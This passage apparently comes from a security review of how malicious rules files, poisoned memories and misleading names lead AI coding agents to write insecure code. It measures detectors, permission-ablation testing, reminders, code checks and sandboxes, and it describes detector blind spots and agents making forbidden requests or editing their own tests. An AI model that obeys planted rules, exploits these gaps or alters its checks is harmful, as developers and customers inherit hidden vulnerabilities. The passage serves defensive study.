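| Chance of catching one flaw | Similar to | At least one of five caught | All five caught |
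|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | People who found MD5 without a security instruction | 69% | 0.04% |
| 46% | People who found the password in the log with an instruction | 95% | 2% |
| 75% | The best AI reviewers in SecPRBench | 99.9% | 24% |

Reviewers will probably catch some flaws and miss others, and the attacker needs only one to reach customers. But a single catch can expose the malicious rule if somebody asks why the assistant wrote the code that way. If the reviewer only asks for a missing login check to be added, the rule will remain in place for the next change.

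The calculation also overstates how well review protects the defender, because reviewers' mistakes are not independent. The eight models in SecPRBench missed the same 23 flaws far more often than chance would explain. If a rule produces one kind of flaw, a given reviewer will tend to either catch it every time or miss it every time.

Repetition can also make a flaw harder for reviewers to catch. If five pages lack a login check, each may go to a different colleague, who sees only that page. Once the pages are in the project, they become examples of how the project does things, both for the assistant that writes the sixth page and for whoever reviews it. In another CRBugBench task, Claude Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

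## Checks on rules files and on generated code

Automatic checks can inspect a rules file before the assistant reads it, inspect the code the assistant writes, or limit what the assistant can do in between. Most published tests cover checks on the rules file.

### Scanning the rules file

Several research groups and companies have built detectors for injected instructions, and Wang and colleagues tested five of them on rules files. They collected 100 harmless files from public projects and made a malicious copy of each by adding their package instruction at the top.

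| Detector | Method | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | A small classifier trained on known injections | 100% | 3% |
| PromptGuard | A small classifier from Meta | 46% | 5% |
| DataSentinel | A model must repeat a secret key after reading the file, and a failure counts as an alarm | 49% | 16% |
| PIShield | A probe examines the internal state of a Llama model as it reads the file | 21% | 11% |
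| PromptArmor | GPT-5 judges whether the file contains an injection | 20% | 34% |

ProtectAI-DeBERTa flagged three harmless files and no malicious ones. The two detectors that caught the most attacks also raised many false alarms.

Detectors like these look for instructions in text that shouldn't contain any, such as a web page an assistant is summarising. A rules file consists of instructions, and Wang and colleagues give this as the reason for PromptArmor's false alarms. A harmless rule that names the team's preferred date library has the same form as a malicious rule that names the attacker's package. To tell them apart, a detector would need information about who owns the package.

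With 100 files in each group, the rates are approximate. PIShield's actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 19%. The malicious files also all contained the same kind of attack in the same place, although the attack works elsewhere in a file too. In a separate test, OpenCode imported the attacker's package in 83% of tasks with the instruction at the top of the file, 74% with it in the middle and 77% with it at the end. Wang and colleagues did not test how well the detectors find a malicious instruction in the middle of a file, or advice to loosen a login check.

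A simpler scanner searches for suspicious words. Santos de Moura and colleagues kept words such as "security" and "attack" out of their 24 malicious files, so they expect a keyword filter to miss them. Keyword matching can also cause false alarms. In *SkillGate* (2026), two scanners that matched security vocabulary raised many on harmless files, often at a severity that would interrupt the developer. Such a filter could flag a good rule about storing passwords but pass one that calls safety checks clutter.

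*SkillGate* concerns skills, a related kind of instruction file that an agent loads for particular tasks. Skills can include scripts, which may give a scanner more to find than a rules file does, but the results show a similar trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. With a language model added, the scanner did worse on both counts, catching 68 malicious skills and flagging 40 harmless ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) found that scanners with few false alarms can miss most malicious skills.

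*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) traced why detectors miss attacks. When the detectors used only fixed patterns, they missed attacks because they either had no pattern for the harmful behaviour or couldn't capture an instruction written in ordinary language. The second problem is harder to fix for rules files, because a vendor can add a missing pattern but can't list every sentence that might lead to insecure code.

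SkillGate's own detector had the best balance. It caught about 77% of malicious files and flagged 17 of 1,500 harmless ones, or 1.1%.

### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

As with the missing login checks in the earlier example, most alarms will be false if attacks are rare. Suppose again that one rules file in 1,000 is malicious, and that someone scans 1,000 files with PIShield. The expected numbers are

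$$\text{real alarms} = 1 \times 0.79 = 0.79 \qquad \text{false alarms} = 999 \times 0.11 \approx 110$$

Someone who opens every flagged file would read about 140 harmless files for each malicious one and would still miss a fifth of the malicious files.

| Detector | Real alarms per 1,000 files | False alarms per 1,000 files | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.54 | 50 | 1.1% |
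| PIShield | 0.79 | 110 | 0.7% |
| PromptArmor | 0.80 | 340 | 0.2% |
| SkillGate (tested on skills) | 0.77 | 11 | 6.4% |

For half of PIShield's alarms to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 11% to about 0.08%. Confirming such a low rate would take a much larger test. A detector that raises no false alarms on $n$ harmless files could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about $3/n$, so the test would need about 3,800 harmless files with no false alarms.

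The share of PIShield's alarms that are real depends heavily on which files people scan. If one in 20 files from an unknown source were malicious, about 27% of the alarms on those files would be real. A team with a single rules file has an 11% chance of a false alarm, which would take a few minutes of reading to check. But a public collection with thousands of files couldn't block every flagged file without rejecting many good ones.

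### Testing the permissions a file asks for

Another approach tests what the file asks the agent to do. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who wants an agent to rename a function in a project whose rules file also tells it to upload an archive to an outside server. A language model first translates the file into a list of permissions: reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the server. The agent then does the task once with all three permissions, and again with each one removed in turn. The rules file stays the same throughout, so the agent still reads the instruction to upload but may be unable to carry it out.

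If the renamed function passes its tests either way, the task didn't need the permission, and the tool flags the file. Formally, a permission $p$ is unnecessary if

$$\mathrm{Pass}(Y) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{Pass}(Y^{-p}) \;\wedge\; \mathcal{A}(C^{-p}) \subsetneq \mathcal{A}(C)$$

Here $Y$ is the code the agent produces with all permissions, and $Y^{-p}$ is the code it produces without $p$. $\mathcal{A}(C)$ and $\mathcal{A}(C^{-p})$ are the sets of actions the agent can take in each case. The last condition requires that removing $p$ reduces the set of actions the agent can take. For example, removing permission to read one file changes nothing if the agent can still read the whole folder.

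The tool flagged all 314 malicious files in the test and 3 of 85 harmless ones (3.5%). It took an average of 44 seconds and cost an average of 22 cents per file. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, that false-alarm rate would produce about 35 false alarms for each malicious file caught. Shi and colleagues used one model and one task, renaming a function. A harmless rule about publishing documentation, for example, may need permissions that renaming a function does not, so they recommend testing each file on tasks that cover its intended use.

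The malicious files came from the experiments by Liu and colleagues on harmful commands. A rule to leave out a login check, weaken a header or write a fallback key needs no extra permission, so this method has nothing to remove. It might catch an instruction to install an attacker's package, because that requires a network connection, but so do many legitimate tasks.

### Filtering preferences and asking for secure code

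Chen and colleagues tested a filter against their insecure memories. Before the assistant stores a preference, a language model judges whether any part of it could lead to insecure code. GPT-4o caught all 29 risky preferences it checked and took about 1.5 seconds per preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught all 28 it checked and took about 2.9 seconds per preference.

The test contained no harmless preferences, so it gives no false-alarm rate, and a model that objected to everything would have scored perfectly too. Each preference also named an insecure choice. A rules file could instead state that a gateway has already verified every login, a claim a filter can't check without knowing the system. Santos de Moura and colleagues plan to have a model review rules files before a session starts, and to count both the malicious files it catches and the genuine ones it flags.

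Chen and colleagues also tried leaving the insecure memory in place and adding a sentence, either in the request or in a second memory, that asked the assistant to consider security risks and write the code securely. They tested this on the 57 tasks in which an assistant had produced vulnerable code only because of the insecure memory. They calculated the scores as in their main experiment, from the chance that at least one of several programs is vulnerable and the chance that at least one works.

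| Assistant and place of the added sentence | Vulnerable code, before → after | Working code, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, request | 53.4% → 29.0% | 77.8% → 61.9% |
| ChatGPT, memory | 53.4% → 21.8% | 77.8% → 65.5% |
| Gemini, request | 53.8% → 20.2% | 75.4% → 69.4% |
| Gemini, memory | 53.8% → 34.1% | 75.4% → 76.6% |

The security requirement lowered the vulnerability score by 19.7 to 33.6 points. The score for these tasks was zero without the insecure memory, so the requirement undid 37% to 62% of the increase. It also lowered ChatGPT's score for working code by up to 15.9 points. In one case, ChatGPT added a list of approved packages to a function, which then rejected valid packages in the tests. A developer who sees failures like that may be tempted to delete the security requirement.

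A reminder did much less against the misleading variable names that Chang and colleagues planted. Across 30 combinations of agent and model, it lowered the attack's average success rate only from 22.3% to 19.2%. The rate fell in 13 combinations, rose in 15 and stayed the same in two. Chang and colleagues point out that the names don't contradict the reminder, because they make the insecure choice look like an established project convention. For the same reason, a reminder might not stop a plausible but false rule about a gateway.

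Deleting a bad instruction is safer than adding a better one to overrule it. When Chen and colleagues added a new preference that only partly conflicted with a stored insecure one, both ChatGPT and Gemini kept the old preference and continued to write vulnerable code. When the new preference directly contradicted the old one, ChatGPT replaced the old entry. Gemini stored both, but its code became about as safe as it had been without any memory. In a rules file, adding a corrective line would leave the model with two conflicting rules, and Claude Code may follow either.

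### Checking the code itself

Checks on code have an advantage over scans of rules files because insecure code is common even without an attacker, and a check that finds it is useful whatever the cause. Suppose an assistant omits the login check on 5% of new pages, and a test catches 95% of these cases but wrongly fails 1% of the other pages. Among 1,000 pages, the test would find about 48 real flaws and raise about 10 false alarms. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the ratio of real flaws to false alarms improves when the target appears in one case in 20 instead of one in 1,000.

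Each of the four flaws calls for a different check.

| Flaw | Most suitable checks | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token signature not verified | Static analysis; a test with a forged token | Whether a gateway has already verified the token (static analysis) |
| Page without a login | A test that requests every page without a token | A page that someone has wrongly put on the test's list of public pages |
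| Hardcoded credential | Secret scanning for keys in known formats; static analysis for any fixed text used as a key; a test that starts the program without its key | Plain words such as "changeme" (secret scanning) |
| Code that sends data out | Comparison of packages and addresses with an approved list; a test that captures outgoing messages | A stranger's account at an approved service |
| Missing or weakened header | A test of the exact headers that the live server sends | Pages that the test doesn't request |

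Measured detection rates for these flaws are scarcer than ratings such as MITRE's. Static analysis also raises false alarms. Of the 31 false alarms Dhuri found, eight concerned database commands that the program assembled from pieces of text. This is dangerous if a piece comes from a visitor, but in these cases every piece was a constant in the program, and the visitor's data went in safely.

Rules for detecting leaks have a similar weakness. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for research agents, reports 34 critical findings from a security scan. Of these, 28 came from three rules that fire when a package both reads an environment variable and contacts another computer. The library's maintainers had already identified this pattern as a regular source of false alarms, because a program that uses an outside service normally reads its key and then sends it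 to that service. The two lines below would trigger such a rule equally:

```python
# Ordinary: the weather service receives its own key
requests.get(WEATHER_URL, headers={"X-Api-Key": os.environ["WEATHER_KEY"]})

# Leak: another company receives the same key
requests.get(STATS_URL, headers={"X-Api-Key": os.environ["WEATHER_KEY"]})
```

The two lines differ in where they send the key, so a check can tell them apart only if the approved list records which address may receive which key.

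A check can also run too early to find a flaw. Chang and colleagues ran seven analysers, including Semgrep and CodeQL, on files with the attacker's names. None flagged the targeted flaw, because it appeared only when an agent completed the code. The researchers then checked the completed code with Semgrep and another static analyser, Bandit. Their figures can't show how many flaws those two tools miss, because a flaw that both missed would have counted as a failed attack.

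Negative tests, such as the one with a forged token, avoid much of this uncertainty because they run the program. If a stranger's request returns the list of orders, the page's access control doesn't work. But a coding agent may edit the tests together with the code, so the team also has to control who can change the tests.

### Controls that don't depend on the model

Permission settings and sandboxes apply whatever the rules file contains, but they could enforce only a small share of the security rules in the CLAUDE.md files that Yan studied. A language model that compared the rules with these controls found a matching control for 31.5% of rules about destructive commands, 26.5% of those about network access, 20% about secrets, and 6.9% about authorization and approval. The true rates are probably lower, because human reviewers accepted only about a third of the model's matches.

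Coverage is low because built-in controls work on commands, file paths and web domains, but most rules about the four flaws concern the contents or meaning of code.

| Flaw | What built-in controls can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication bypass | Require approval before the agent edits the file with the central login check | Decide whether a new page needs a login |
| Hardcoded credential | Keep the agent away from files that hold real keys | Stop it from inventing a fallback key |
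| Code that sends data out | Restrict installation commands and connections during the session | Restrict what the finished software does on a customer-facing server |
| Disabled security header | Require approval before the agent edits the file with the header settings | Notice that a new application has no headers |

Dhuri tested a stricter control, a filter placed between the agents and a simulated online service. The filter used a fixed list of forbidden requests and no language model. In 90 runs behind the filter, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode faced temptations such as a destructive shortcut or a planted instruction to send out an access token. An agent tried to make a forbidden request in five runs, three without a rules file and two with one. All five runs used OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, and the filter blocked all 11 forbidden requests.

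The experiment doesn't show how a rules file compares with the filter, because an error in Dhuri's script left the filter on in every run without a file and every run with the security rules. Only runs with a neutral file went without the filter, and forbidden requests reached the service in seven of those 45 runs. The filter works only where a team can list the forbidden requests in advance. A team can do that for a firewall with approved destinations, but not for a login check on a page that doesn't exist yet.

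Vendors already offer several controls of this kind. As of August 2026, when Yan collected the rules files, Claude Code's documentation described rules that allow an action, deny it or require the developer's approval. It also described sandboxes for files and network connections, and restrictions that an organisation can impose on all its users. Developers can give the sandbox a list of allowed domains, but it blocks other addresses only if the developer or the organisation also turns on a stricter setting. Another setting hides named credential files and environment variables from commands that run in the sandbox.

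Teams can add their own checks through hooks, which are programs that Claude Code runs before an action. For example, a hook could call a secret scanner before each commit, but somebody has to write or install the hook.

In October 2026, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode all had permission prompts. Dhuri turned them off with command-line options to measure the effect of the rules file alone. The option for Codex also removed its sandbox. Wang and colleagues ran their agents in automatic modes too, so neither study shows how often developers would have stopped an attack if they had seen each prompt.

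Built-in controls may be most useful for protecting the other checks. A team can't write a permission rule that detects a missing login, but it can deny the agent access to the tests that do, the approved list of destinations and the rules file itself. Such a rule restricts only the agent, so a malicious package that runs outside the sandbox could still rewrite those files, as the library in NVIDIA's demonstration rewrote AGENTS.md. To guard against this, the team can run the tests on a separate server, using the copy that its maintainers have already accepted.
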